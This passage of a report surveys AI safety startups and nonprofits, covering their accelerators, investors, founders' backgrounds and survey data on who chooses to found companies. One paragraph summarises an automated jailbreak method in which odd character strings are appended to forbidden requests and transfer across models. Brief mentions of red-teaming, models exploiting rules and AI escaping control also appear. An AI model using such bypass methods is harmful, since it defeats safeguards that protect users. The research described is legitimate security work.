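| AI Leadership Collective | Rupi Sureshkumar, Cecilia Callas | Fellowships for safety-minded lab employees | Nonprofit | San Francisco |

Only three of the eleven were companies, though Wiser Human, Lyra and Live Theory were considering a for-profit form. Of the eleven, Live Theory comes closest to conceptual alignment research. It wanted $100,000 to $500,000 to support about four people working on ideas that are hard to capture in a fixed definition, such as power-seeking. A programme that accepted only companies with a product would probably have rejected it.

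The cohort also shows how hard it is to match founders. Finding a co-founder was a main purpose of the programme, but seven of the eleven organisations listed a single founder. Nine of the 16 founders (56%) had a partner. Catalyze's original target was that, four months after the programme, at least 60% of participants would be working with a co-founder they had met there. The 56% and 60% figures aren't strictly comparable, since some partners may have known each other already and the list leaves out participants who didn't found anything.

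Mehta and Thibodeau had each been building tools to automate safety research before they founded Coordinal Research together. Coordinal was a nonprofit, although Thibodeau had previously set up a public benefit corporation because a for-profit seemed likely to grow faster. By the time Catalyze reported on the programme's results, the three organisations it chose to highlight had all raised money from its circle of donors and investors. Coordinal had raised $110,000, Luthien nearly $190,000 of the $500,000 it sought (38%), and Wiser Human $15,000 of the $400,000 it sought (4%).

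Catalyze had hoped that at least 30% of its organisations would each raise more than $1 million within a year. The highlighted sums were far below that, but Luthien's covered only two months of fundraising, and other donors may have given more since.

Participants estimated that the programme brought their plans forward by an average of about 11 months. Dhyani told Catalyze about starting with no idea how to build a company or a nonprofit, and Mehta could not imagine Coordinal existing without the programme. Catalyze collected these comments itself, and founders who hope for further introductions have a reason to praise the programme. Even so, the comments differ from Kran's account of Seldon's first batch, whose founders already knew what they wanted to do.

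Records of what the eleven did later are incomplete, and nobody appears to have published a count of how many were still running in 2026. Callas said it had secured seed funding for a project on AI safety communications and was moving into that work, so its fellowship plan may have changed. Luthien, one of Catalyze's best-funded nonprofits, was due to pitch at Seldon's closing event in San Francisco in April 2026. Dhyani had described Luthien as definitely a nonprofit a year earlier, but Seldon invests in startups, so Luthien may have added or switched to a company by then in order to seek money from investors.

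### Where venture partners live and studied

Lerner and Nanda examined who makes decisions at the largest American venture firms. The top 50 firms, about 5% of the total, accounted for half of all the money venture firms raised between 2014 and 2018. Of their American partners, 69% were based in the San Francisco Bay Area and more than 90% in the Bay Area, Boston or New York.

Lerner and Nanda looked separately at the 265 partners who sat on at least one company's board, because some firms give the title of partner to people who don't make investment decisions. Three-quarters of this group had attended an Ivy League university, Caltech, MIT or Stanford. Nearly 30% had graduated from Harvard's or Stanford's business school, and 91% were men.

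These numbers are several years old and cover venture capital in general, but they help explain why location matters, since so many deals come through investors' professional networks. A founder in San Francisco might have a former colleague who works for an investor or a neighbour who has raised money from one, while an equally good founder in Warsaw may have to email investors they don't know.

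Going by the Chicago fund's records, and assuming other funds are equally selective, a founder who wants five funds to take a close look would have to reach about 37 through investors' referrals, or about 94 by email or through the funds' own contacts. The introduction itself may explain only part of this difference if investors tend to refer better companies.

NFX Signal, a tool for finding introductions, can search a founder's email account for people who know a given investor, so it is only useful to founders who already have such contacts. It lists Fitz as having connections to 60 other investors.

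Lerner and Nanda acknowledge that clusters such as Silicon Valley benefit founders, since engineers, lawyers and investors are close by. They worry more about the effect elsewhere, because startups have moved to be near investors, and venture firms in other cities might have chosen very different companies.

Safety-focused investors form a still smaller circle. Kran works with both Juniper and Seldon, and Fitz advises Seldon. Juniper and the Safe AI Fund have each invested in a company from Seldon's first batch. BlueDot Impact's *Inside Seldon Lab* advertised dinners where founders could meet Ralston. Startup Intros' *Halcyon Ventures* (2026) lists Ralston alongside Halcyon in a $4.2 million funding round for Asymmetric, a security company. One good introduction can therefore lead to several others. A founder who makes a poor impression on one of these people may find it harder to get a fresh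 hearing from the rest, though no evidence shows how often that happens.

### San Francisco, London and elsewhere

Halcyon, Juniper, Lionheart, Seldon and BlueDot's Incubator Week all operate in or around San Francisco. Seldon required founders to be there full time for three months. It encouraged people from abroad to apply but said only that some visa support might be available, depending on their circumstances. Founders who needed a visa would have to get it before the batch began, and those with young children might have to leave them behind or move the whole family.

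Catalyze originally budgeted $149,000 to house 20 participants in London for two months, or about $3,700 a month each. The stipend was about $2,400 a month. Catalyze considered asking participants to pay for their own housing but feared that some would then be unable to come. The online first phase made it easier to join, since people could test a partnership before they travelled.

Even a London programme had strong links to California. Of the eleven organisations in the cohort, three were based in the Bay Area, More Light was partly in San Francisco, and TamperSec expected to move to the area from Germany. TamperSec and Netholabs were mainly based outside the United States, but both had registered in Delaware, the state whose company law most venture investors know best.

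London does have public money, through Sovereign AI, the British government's £500 million venture fund. In October 2026 the fund invested in Augur, a British security startup, and gave it access to the country's most powerful supercomputer, according to Tech.eu's *The UK government's £500M VC fund invests in UK security startup Augur* (2026). In its *Request for Founders*, the fund calls for companies that can test and monitor AI systems, and argues that Britain is a good place to start one because of its AI Security Institute, safety researchers and large regulated industries. The fund wants Britain to help set the terms on which the world trusts AI. A founder can benefit from that without worrying about catastrophic risk, so this fund may select less for concern about AI than Catalyze did.

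Private safety investors are active in London too. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent to mathematically prove*, reports that the London startup Sequent raised $2.2 million from Frachtis and Jaan Tallinn's investment firm, Metaplanet. Sequent's software searches for mathematical proofs that a program obeys its safety rules. The company is a useful comparison for the five theorists because its work is highly mathematical but produces something a customer can use.

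Halcyon's fund looks less active in Europe. Tech.eu's *Investor profile* (2026) records one European investment between January and early August 2026, in the British company Asymmetric. That may reflect a preference for American companies, a shortage of European ones or gaps in the database.

Founders who can't move can apply to the Safe AI Fund, which accepts startups from anywhere and works with them remotely. Evidence on how visas and location affect other founders is only anecdotal, such as TamperSec's plan to leave Germany. No programme appears to have published how many founders declined a place because of a visa or the cost of moving, or how applicants outside the main cities fared.

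### Do they widen the pool?

A programme widens the pool of founders and researchers if it helps people whom ordinary investors would have refused, or who would never have applied. Picking people who already look like venture founders and preparing them for the next investor only applies the usual selection criteria earlier. Without records of the people each programme rejected, the best available evidence is what the programmes train people to do.

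Much of the Safe AI Fund's training prepares founders to raise ordinary venture capital. The fund introduces its companies to leading venture investors and helps them complete their next funding round. McKay, in *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups*, adds that Ralston coaches them on applying to Y Combinator. This help is valuable to a founder in a distant city who has a good product and no contacts, but it can't do much for someone whose work a venture fund would never invest in.

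Similarly, Kran counts "pivots into more viable business models" among Seldon's achievements, and the event BlueDot hosted was advertised as explaining how to present defensive technology so that it could produce "venture-scale outcomes". Seldon sees a risk that some companies will drift from the most important safety problems, and tries to prevent this through advice and help with governance. But a team that must please both Seldon and a later investor has a reason to choose problems with large markets.

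The Safe AI Fund would refuse the five conceptual alignment theorists because they have no company. Halcyon asks for product experience and Juniper is interested in experimental researchers, so the theorists would struggle at both, though they could ask Halcyon's nonprofit side for a grant. Catalyze accepted Live Theory, so it might have taken one or two of them and paired them with someone who could raise money and hire staff.

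Catalyze therefore has the best claim to have widened the pool, but it had little money to do so. By mid-2024 it had raised $130,000, about a quarter of the most Seldon would invest in one team. DNV's commitment to Juniper's second fund alone was 19 times as large.

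## Backgrounds of founders who have raised money for safety companies

Investors have funded many scientists to start AI safety companies, including professors and former researchers at AI labs. Most of these scientists had a plan for a product, and many worked with someone who had already built a company. A few raised large sums without a product to sell.

### Thirteen companies and their founders

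Twelve of the thirteen companies below sell, or plan to sell, ways to test, understand, secure, insure or verify AI systems and other software. The exception, Safe Superintelligence, aims to build a safe AI system. All thirteen have raised money from investors and publicly named their founders.

The list over-represents companies that are well known among AI safety researchers. Much of the information comes from companies and their investors, who have an incentive to describe the founders favourably. "Not known" means that no example turned up, though one may exist.

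| Company | Founders and leaders, with previous work | Doctorate | Earlier company | Published safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | Eric Ho and Dan Balsam, RippleMatch; Tom McGrath, Google DeepMind | McGrath | RippleMatch (Ho) | How AI models work internally |
| SafeWorld | Ding Zhao, Carnegie Mellon; Kyle Wong, StartX; Simo Rachidi, Salesforce | Zhao | Pixlee (Wong), several others (Rachidi) | Safety of autonomous machines |
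| Gray Swan | Zico Kolter, Matt Fredrikson and Andy Zou, Carnegie Mellon | Kolter, Fredrikson | Not known | Attacks on AI models |
| Safe Intelligence | Alessio Lomuscio, Imperial College London; Steven Willmott, hired as chief executive | Both | 3scale (Willmott) | Verification of AI models |
| Virtue AI | Bo Li, Dawn Song, Carlos Guestrin and Sanmi Koyejo, all professors | All four | Turi (Guestrin), Oasis Labs (Song) | Trustworthiness of AI models |
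| Irregular | Dan Lahav, IBM; Omer Nevo, Google | Not known | NeoWize (Nevo) | Protecting AI models from theft |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | Rune Kvist, Anthropic; Brandon Wang, Thiel fellow; Rajiv Dattani, McKinsey and METR | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Haize Labs | Leonard Tang, Richard Liu and Steve Li, Harvard students | Not known | Not known | Attacks on AI models |
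| Alice | Noam Schwartz, SimilarWeb | Not known | TapDog (Schwartz) | Not known |
| Theorem | Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, researchers | Gross | Not known | Proofs about small AI models |
| Sequent | Charles Cooper, Vyper; Ramana Kumar, Google DeepMind | Kumar | Not known | How AI systems exploit badly written rules |
| &Truth | Clark Barrett, Stanford; Ilya Sergey, National University of Singapore; Chris Hsu, Kilometre Capital | Barrett, Sergey | Not known | Verification of AI models |
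| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever and Daniel Levy, OpenAI; Daniel Gross, investor | Sutskever, Levy | OpenAI (Sutskever), Cue (Gross) | Supervising AI systems more capable than their overseers |

The next table lists each company's first product and a recent funding round. Startups usually call their rounds pre-seed, seed, Series A, Series B and so on, in that order. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

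| Company | City or country | First product | Funding round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | San Francisco | Tool for inspecting and adjusting the inside of AI models | $150 million Series B, February 2026 |
| SafeWorld | Palo Alto | Simulator that tests robots around people | $12.2 million seed, October 2026 |
| Gray Swan | Pittsburgh | Red-teaming and protection for AI models | $40 million Series A, 2026 |
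| Safe Intelligence | London | Software that checks AI models against wide ranges of inputs | £4.15 million seed, date not known |
| Virtue AI | San Francisco | Red-teaming and safeguards | $30 million, second quarter of 2025 |
| Irregular | Israel and San Francisco | Security tests for advanced AI models | $80 million, September 2025 |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | San Francisco | Safety standard and insurance for AI | $15 million, July 2025 |
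| Haize Labs | New York | Automated red-teaming | $12.5 million, fourth quarter of 2025 |
| Alice | Israel | Detection of harmful online content | $140 million, August 2026 |
| Theorem | San Francisco | Tool that proves AI-written code correct | $6 million seed, January 2026 |
| Sequent | London | Tool that proves software obeys its safety rules | $2.2 million pre-seed, November 2026 |
| &Truth | Palo Alto and Singapore | None yet | $70 million seed, October 2026 |
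| Safe Superintelligence | Palo Alto and Tel Aviv | None yet | About $3 billion in total |

At least nine of the thirteen teams include someone with a doctorate, at least eleven include someone who has published safety research, and at least seven include someone who had founded a company before. A research career therefore does not prevent founders from raising money, and in this group it is more common than experience starting a company.

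These figures do not show what improves a founder's chances, because the tables leave out everyone investors rejected. If 70 teams with a repeat founder and 600 without one had looked for money, investors would have funded 7 of the 70 (10%) and 6 of the 600 (1%), so experience would look like a great advantage. The tables would be identical if only 14 teams with a repeat founder and 12 without one had applied, but investors would then have funded half of each group, and experience would have made no difference.

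They also probably overstate how common researchers are. New Market Pitch's *All the fundraising deals in the AI safety market* lists 33 deals between January 2025 and March 2026, worth $817 million. Only two of the deals were for companies in the tables, Virtue AI and Haize Labs. Security platforms account for 46% of the money, and governance and compliance tools for another 21%. Many of these companies help businesses control how their staff use AI, and their founders may come from corporate security instead of research, though the list does not describe their careers.

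That list is incomplete too, leaving out two Goodfire rounds and one by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company that would add $215 million, or about a quarter, to its total. It is still useful for judging the size of a normal deal. The median was $12.5 million, and five companies raised more than half of the money.

### How Goodfire's founders came together

Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. Its founders include someone who had started a company before, an engineer from that company and a well-known researcher.

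Eric Ho started RippleMatch, an AI recruitment company, after a frustrating job search in his last year at Yale, according to Contrary Research, which profiles private companies. Dan Balsam was its founding engineer. By the time they left in 2023, RippleMatch had raised about $80 million, and its customers included about a tenth of the 500 largest American companies.

Ho left because he worried that AI could cause a catastrophe. That December, in *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas* (Ho, 2023), he argued, like Carol, that a company could grow faster than a nonprofit. He also expected businesses to spend a mid-to-high single-digit percentage of their AI budgets on risk and compliance. If they spent $400 billion a year on AI, 5% would be $20 billion, enough to support several large companies.

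Ho had not yet settled on a product. His ideas included software for testing AI models, red-teaming, audits and monitoring. He began with a concern about safety and a talent for building companies, then looked for a business that suited both.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research replied that such a company could drift away from safety, partly because some investors and employees would care only about the product. Ho agreed that the choice of business model and investors mattered a great deal.

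Tom McGrath had a doctorate and had co-founded the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He left in March 2024 to join South Park Commons, a community for technologists deciding what to do next, because he wanted to make interpretability useful by starting a company. He had written a document with many of the same ideas that Ho and Balsam had, and the three founded Goodfire in June.

Two months later, Goodfire's founders raised $7 million. Deng (2024), in *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, introduced them by their previous jobs and described a product that Goodfire would not release until December. The investors had no sales to examine, so they backed the team and a plan.

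Goodfire's Ember finds patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to ideas such as sarcasm or a formal tone. A developer can strengthen or weaken a pattern to change how the model writes, or search a large collection of text for examples that trigger it. With Ember, Goodfire turned a technique from research papers into a product it could charge for by the amount of text processed.

Ho's record mattered to investors. Work-Bench recalls in *Goodfire raises $150M Series B to advance the frontier of AI interpretability* that it had known Ho for more than eight years and had invested in RippleMatch. Menlo Ventures, the lead investor in the Series A, praises Ho in *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* for taking his last company past $10 million in annual recurring revenue, and then McGrath and the other researchers. Anthropic joined the same round, its first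 direct investment in another company.

By August 2025, Goodfire had raised $57 million, while two other interpretability startups, Tilde and Wisent, had raised $8 million and no more than £500,000 respectively, according to Contrary Research. Ho's reputation may explain part of the gap, but so may McGrath's, and the companies also differ in age and technology.

Goodfire was valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026. In November, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI's leaders had spoken to Goodfire several times while trying to understand how OpenAI's models had caused security breaches. If OpenAI had bought the company for $5 billion, a fund with a 10% stake would have received $500 million, more than the $300 million that the example fund at the start needed from all thirty of its companies combined.

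### SafeWorld and the division of labour

SafeWorld has a similar team but works on robots. Ding Zhao directs the Safe AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University, has worked at Google DeepMind and has studied autonomous machines for more than 17 years. Kyle Wong founded Pixlee, which sold marketing software to more than 1,000 brands, and ran it until another company bought it. He then led StartX, an accelerator for founders connected to Stanford. Simo Rachidi founded several startups and was a senior engineer at Salesforce.

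Their product grew out of a problem in Zhao's field. A company can't put people in danger to find out whether a warehouse robot will hit a worker, and physical tests are too slow to cover every unusual situation. SafeWorld's software simulates the robot and the people around it. A customer might start with a past accident in which a worker stepped out from behind a shelf, then run thousands of versions with different speeds, distances and reactions. The customer can repeat the tests after every software update.

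In October 2026 SafeWorld announced $12.2 million in seed funding and early trials with car makers, warehouse automation firms and medical device makers. One lead investor said the team combined world-class research with "exceptional commercial execution", and the other mentioned its technical skill and ambition. According to a16z Speedrun's *SafeWorld*, the company had six employees, so it raised about $2 million per employee.

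Zhao's research was unusually easy to turn into a business. Factories already have to protect their workers, so SafeWorld can sell them a cheaper way to do it. It is less clear how much the work would help with the dangers that worry Ho, such as an advanced AI system escaping human control.

At both companies, the repeat founder is chief executive. McGrath is Goodfire's chief scientist, and Wong runs SafeWorld. Safe Intelligence divided the work the same way. Alessio Lomuscio, a professor at Imperial College London, launched it in 2021 and is now its chief technology officer, while Steven Willmott joined as chief executive. Willmott previously led 3scale, a software company that Red Hat bought.

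Safe Intelligence's software checks how an AI model responds to a range of conditions at once, such as every change in light that a sunset could cause while an aircraft lands. Silverman says in *Safe Intelligence raises £4m to build safe and reliable AI* that possible customers include banks and aviation companies. Lomuscio had decades of research to draw on, but the university also credited the "seasoned entrepreneurs and investors" who had joined him.

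A researcher who has never run a company can therefore raise money by finding a partner who has. Finding one may be difficult, since most organisations in Catalyze's London cohort had a single founder.

### Professors who did without a commercial partner

Gray Swan's founders are all researchers. Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson are on the faculty at Carnegie Mellon, and *Gray Swan AI*, a software directory page, lists Andy Zou as the third founder. Kolter also sits on OpenAI's board and chairs its safety and security committee.

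The three are known for finding ways to bypass AI models' safeguards. In 2023 they published an automated method for finding strings of odd characters that, when added to a forbidden request, make a model answer it. A string found on one model often worked on others, including some whose internals the researchers could not inspect. A company would want to know about such a weakness before releasing a chatbot, so their research led fairly directly to a service they could sell.

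Gray Swan's investors emphasised the founders' research. Madrona's *Defining The Frontier of AI Security* describes Kolter and Fredrikson as having a combination of expertise that almost nobody else has. Wing Venture Capital, the other lead investor, introduces them as Carnegie Mellon faculty in *Investing in Gray Swan*. Gray Swan stresses that they spent over a decade studying how AI systems fail under attack, and that leading labs already use its services. The company already had customers when it raised the $40 million, so investors were not funding it for the founders' research alone.

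Virtue AI also has four professors as founders, but two of them had already started companies. Carlos Guestrin co-founded Turi, a machine learning company that Apple bought in 2016, and Dawn Song founded Oasis Labs.

Customers can test the research methods behind all these companies on their own systems and see the results. Kolter and Fredrikson attack real models, Zhao simulates real machines, and Lomuscio checks how real models respond to new conditions. Most conceptual alignment researchers have no comparable demonstration, however impressive their academic records.

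### Security specialists and people from AI labs

The Israeli company Alice, formerly called ActiveFence, spent eight years cataloguing harmful online material. It now uses that archive to test AI models, and its customers include Anthropic, Google and Cohere, according to *Alice raises $140mn to stress-test the models Anthropic and Google ship* (Dina, 2026). The company had data and experience that AI labs wanted, so its chief executive, Noam Schwartz, did not need a research record in alignment.

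Irregular's founders have more mixed backgrounds. Dan Lahav worked on AI at IBM and helped write a 2024 report on how labs could protect their models from theft. Omer Nevo worked at Google and had founded NeoWize. Irregular tests whether AI models could help hackers and how well labs could defend themselves.

Sometimes an investor chooses the problem first and then the founders. Ballistic Ventures, a security venture firm, created WitnessAI in 2023 and picked its founders. The company, which helps businesses control how they use AI, raised $27.5 million at launch and another $58 million in early 2026. A theorist with an original idea can't apply for a position like that, because the firm has already decided what the company will do.

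Experience at an AI lab also helps founders who are not researchers. Rune Kvist was an early employee of Anthropic before he helped start the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. The company checks whether a business's AI systems meet a safety standard, then works with large insurers to cover those that do. His co-founders are Brandon Wang, who held a Thiel fellowship for young people who skip or leave university to build things, and Rajiv Dattani. Dattani had been an insurance partner at the consulting firm McKinsey and had worked at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Most of the company's $15 million came from the investment firm NFDG, according to The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025).

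People at the labs also invest in safety startups. White Circle, a Paris company that tries to stop AI models from misbehaving in the workplace, raised $11 million with support from leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind (Nolan, 2026, *White Circle raises $11 million to stop AI models from going rogue*). Executives from DeepMind and Nvidia invested in SafeWorld. A former lab employee may therefore already know possible investors and customers, as well as the technology.

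### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence, which still has nothing to sell, is the best evidence that investors do not fund only product builders. When Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross started the company in 2024, they said that its first product would be a safe superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than people) and that the company would do nothing else until then.

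Few scientists have a record like Sutskever's. In 2012 he helped create AlexNet, an image recognition system whose success persuaded many researchers to switch to neural networks. He later co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist while it developed the GPT models. In 2023 he helped lead an OpenAI team that studied how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves.

Investors relied on Gross's experience as a founder and investor as well as on scientific reputation. He had sold a startup called Cue to Apple, worked as a partner at Y Combinator and co-founded NFDG, the firm that later backed the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. The other two founders of Safe Superintelligence were researchers. Gross left for Meta in 2025, after the company had raised most of its money, and Sutskever became chief executive.

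In April 2025 investors valued the company at $32 billion. An investor who bought shares at that price and wanted to triple their money on average would need an expected exit value of $96 billion, even without later dilution. With a 5% chance of success, the company would have to be worth about $1.9 trillion if it succeeded. That value is easier to imagine for a company that owns a superintelligent AI system than for one that sells testing software.

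Safe Superintelligence offers investors a chance at an enormous market, as do the famous researchers' companies that IT Juzi described, so its success in raising money does not show that investors will pay for theory. It has published so little that outsiders can't tell how much of its research concerns alignment.

### When a proof is the product

Formal verification is closer to theoretical alignment research. It uses mathematics to prove that a program obeys a rule in every possible case, whereas an ordinary test covers only the cases someone tries.

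Suppose a bank program lets a customer withdraw an amount *w* from a balance *b* only if *w* ≤ *b*. If a computer stores each number in 64 bits, there are 2¹²⁸ possible combinations, and a machine that tested a billion a second would need about 10²² years to try them all. A short proof covers every combination, because if *w* ≤ *b*, the remaining balance, *b* − *w*, can't be below zero.

Real programs are much longer, and experts used to need months or years to write the proofs by hand. AI models can now do much of that work. They sometimes make mistakes, but a separate program can check every step and reject a faulty proof. A method that once suited only a few critical systems, such as aircraft controls, might therefore have a large market.

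Sequent's founders met because of a failure that such a proof could have prevented. Charles Cooper leads Vyper, a programming language for the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. In 2021 he accidentally introduced a flaw into its compiler, the program that turns code into instructions a computer can run. Two years later, attackers used the flaw to steal more than $60 million from the exchange Curve and other projects.

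Ramana Kumar offered to help prove the compiler correct. He had co-created CakeML, a compiler proved correct down to machine code, and had worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind. Their work together became Sequent, and Curve became its first paying customer. According to Dina, Sequent's software has proved that users of one type of Curve trading pool can't take more than a set limit from depositors.

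&Truth has raised 32 times as much as Sequent without announcing a product or a customer. Clark Barrett directs Stanford's Center for Automated Reasoning and leads development of cvc5, a program that solves logical problems. Ilya Sergey founded a verification research group in Singapore. Their partner, Chris Hsu, ran the investment firm Kilometre Capital and was a managing director at the hedge fund Citadel. Here too, scientists joined someone with business experience. Barrett and Hsu are co-chief executives.

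TrustList's *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs* notes that the company says its investors include leaders in AI safety and venture capital but has not named them. The company also plans to release its basic libraries for free. Investors funded a good deal of theoretical work that anyone will be able to use, presumably because they expect the company to sell tools or services built on it.

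Jason Gross, the founder of Theorem, wrote his doctoral thesis at MIT on computer-checked proofs. He and Rajashree Agrawal had also worked on proofs about how small AI models behave. They raised $6 million for Theorem to check code written by AI.

These founders have theoretical training and are also known for software or methods that other people can use. Barrett is known for cvc5, Kumar for CakeML, and Gross for his work on verified cryptographic code that runs in popular web browsers. An investor who can't follow the mathematics can still see that it works in practice.

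Conceptual alignment researchers mostly produce papers and essays, and they rarely have credentials of that kind. Nobody has surveyed how many have built widely used software, started a company or led a team at a major lab, but the number must be small because there are few such researchers.

Kumar comes closest to being an exception. At DeepMind he studied how AI systems follow a rule as written without achieving its purpose, a central problem in alignment. But the company he co-founded sells proofs about code, and his earlier work on a compiler prepared him for that more directly.

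The two fields differ in how precisely people can state the rule they have to prove. A bank can define exactly what it means for a balance never to fall below zero, but nobody can yet define as precisely what it means for an AI system never to deceive its user. Sequent can begin once a customer has stated a rule, while many conceptual researchers are still working out what the rule should be.

### Founders who rely on grants

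If investors and donors chose completely different people, nonprofit founders should have very different careers from company founders. The five nonprofits below, which rely mainly on grants and donations, are well-known examples and again not a random sample.

| Organisation | Founders and previous work | Doctorate | Earlier company | Published safety research | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
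| METR, Berkeley | Beth Barnes, OpenAI | Not known | Not known | Ways for people to supervise AI | Tests of what AI models can do on their own |
| Redwood Research, Berkeley | Buck Shlegeris, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with others | Not known | Not known | Control of untrustworthy AI models | Research and experiments |
| Transluce, San Francisco | Jacob Steinhardt, University of California, Berkeley; Sarah Schwettmann, MIT | Both | Not known | Reliability and interpretability of AI models | Free tools for examining AI models |
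| Timaeus, several countries | Jesse Hoogland, physics graduate, with others | Not known | Not known | How AI models develop during training | Mathematical research and experiments |
| LawZero, Montreal | Yoshua Bengio, Université de Montréal | Bengio | Element AI | Safer designs for AI systems | Research on safer AI systems |

The researchers on the two lists have a lot in common. Steinhardt and Kolter are both professors who study when AI models fail, and Barnes and McGrath each left a leading lab. Transluce and Goodfire both build tools that show what happens inside an AI model, but Transluce gives its tools away.

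Bengio would probably have found it easy to raise venture capital. He shared the Turing Award in 2018, and the software company ServiceNow paid $230 million for his startup Element AI in 2020, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). But he opted out of venture funding and started LawZero as a nonprofit, with about $30 million in donations.

The lists differ more in who works alongside the researchers. Goodfire, SafeWorld, Safe Intelligence, &Truth and Safe Superintelligence each paired scientists with someone who had run or founded a business. None of the five nonprofits is known for such a partnership, though Bengio himself has both scientific and business experience. Nonprofits also need managers and fundraisers, but their founders do not have to persuade anyone that they can build a billion-dollar company.

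Grants can support work like that of Timaeus, whose researchers study how abilities and values form in models during training. They use singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how models learn. They also run experiments, but their work is more theoretical than most of what the thirteen companies do and has no obvious customer.

Donors can also pay for a project before it has results. Former Google researcher Rishub Jain and a co-founder raised $6.5 million for the nonprofit Sampura Research, with another $4.2 million promised. Deccan Chronicle's *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026) explains that they plan to catch misbehaving models by combining human judgement with AI, instead of using AI alone, as is common. The sum is close to the median deal for a safety startup, and a company could plausibly have sold the same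 service.

Some people who donate to AI safety research also invest in safety companies. Jaan Tallinn donated to LawZero, and his investment firm backed Sequent. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropic organisation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, also supported LawZero. Schmidt himself invested in Goodfire, according to Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. Wealthy funders who care about AI risk can pay for theory with one pool of money and buy shares with another. A theorist they don't know may have trouble getting either kind of funding.

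## Who chooses to start a safety company

Investors can choose only among people who want to start a company, and many researchers don't. The best evidence on which researchers do comes from a survey of young scientists in general. The evidence specific to AI safety is little more than an essay by one experienced organiser and the replies to it.

### Founders and joiners

In spring 2010, Roach and Sauermann surveyed 4,282 late-stage doctoral students in science and engineering at 39 American universities (*Founder or Joiner?*, 2013). About 11% said they were likely to start their own company. Another 45%, whom Roach and Sauermann call joiners, did not expect to found a startup but found a research or development career at one attractive. (Georgia Tech's *Study Examines “Joiners” Who Help Make Startups Successful* gives the final figure as 46%.) Of the remaining students, nearly two-thirds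 leaned towards academia.

There were about four joiners for every would-be founder. If AI safety researchers had the same preferences, a group of 100 would include about 11 would-be founders before investors turned anyone away.

Roach and Sauermann measured attitudes to risk by asking students whether they would rather have $1,000 for certain or a 50% chance of $2,000. Students answered on a scale from 0 (strongly preferring the certain money) to 10 (strongly preferring the gamble). The two options are worth the same on average, so someone who neither liked nor disliked risk should have answered near the middle. The average answer was 2.45, so most of the students disliked risk.

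Would-be founders and joiners both tolerated more risk than students who preferred established firms. They also cared more about autonomy and about turning research into products. Neither group differed from those students in its desire for a high income.

Founders differed from joiners mainly in how strongly they held these preferences, and they were more interested in management. The table below, calculated from the study's regression results, shows how the odds of wanting to found a company instead of joining one changed with each preference. Each figure is for a one-point increase on a five-point scale, or the same share of the risk scale, with the other measured traits held constant.

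| Stronger preference for | Change in the odds of wanting to found instead of join |
|---|---|
| Turning research into products | +84% |
| Autonomy | +48% |
| Management work | +27% |
| Risk | +16% |
| Basic research | −11% |

Among the students drawn to startups, 19% wanted to be founders. In a similar group that rated commercial work one point higher, the share would be about 31%. A one-point difference in risk tolerance would raise it only to about 22%. Someone who studies conceptual alignment may therefore avoid founding a company more from a lack of interest in selling things than from a fear of losing money.

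The result for basic research is statistically weak, but it fits a wider pattern. After controlling for other traits, Roach and Sauermann found that an interest in basic research was most strongly linked to wanting an academic career, then to wanting to join a startup, and least to wanting to found one. Researchers interested in basic research who want to work at a startup may mostly prefer joining one to founding one.

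Students in departments that encouraged startup careers were more likely to want to join a startup, but no more likely to want to found one. Students whose adviser had started a company were more likely to want to found one, though this held mostly for those who already had the right preferences. Roach told Georgia Tech that programmes meant to promote entrepreneurship may therefore produce more startup employees than founders.

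Among students who had not wanted a startup career when they began their doctorates, those who thought their research had high commercial value were more likely to want to found a company, even if they otherwise lacked a founder's preferences. An incubator might therefore persuade more researchers by showing them a use for their own work than by telling them that founding is a good career. But only 39% of would-be founders thought their current research had commercial value.

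The survey recorded what students wanted at one moment, so it can't show whether an interest in commercial work made them want to found companies or the other way round. Students who wanted to found a company also may not have gone on to do so, and Roach and Sauermann didn't ask about AI risk.

### Kidd's argument

In *AI safety undervalues founders* (November 2025), Ryan Kidd, who helps run the training programme MATS, argues that AI safety discourages founders in two ways.

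The first is temperament. Kidd thinks the people most alert to catastrophic risk from AI tend to be sceptical, risk-averse and focused on theory, whereas a different kind of person wins over venture investors, launches companies and releases early products. Suppose an investor asks two founders whether their companies could each be worth $1 billion. A sceptic might say there is a 2% chance, while a more typical founder describes how it will happen. The investor may fund the typical founder even if the sceptic's forecast is better.

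The second factor is incentives. Kidd says research roles in AI safety often bring higher status and pay, and better access to offices and advisers, so an ambitious person does better to become a researcher. Many of the field's successful founders, including Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research and Beth Barnes of METR, still spend much of their time on research. Kidd also complains that 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, interviews researchers on its podcast far more often than people who build organisations.

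Kidd traces this to the movements that made AI safety popular, whose founders were mostly academics and individual technology workers. These communities admire original research more than the ability to raise money and organise people, whereas founders have very high status in the wider technology industry.

According to a later version of the essay, applications to become a MATS fellow were growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of researchers in the field was growing only 1.25-fold. At those rates, applications would grow nearly sixfold in three years, but the number of researchers would not quite double. Kidd concludes that the field needs more founders to create training programmes and jobs. The figures are also consistent with many new applicants being unsuitable, which more organisations wouldn't fix.

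Kidd calls the essay "a lot of hot takes with less substantiation than I’d like", discloses a conflict of interest as a founder, and credits ChatGPT as a co-author. The essay includes no pay figures and no survey of temperament.

### How well the temperament claim holds up

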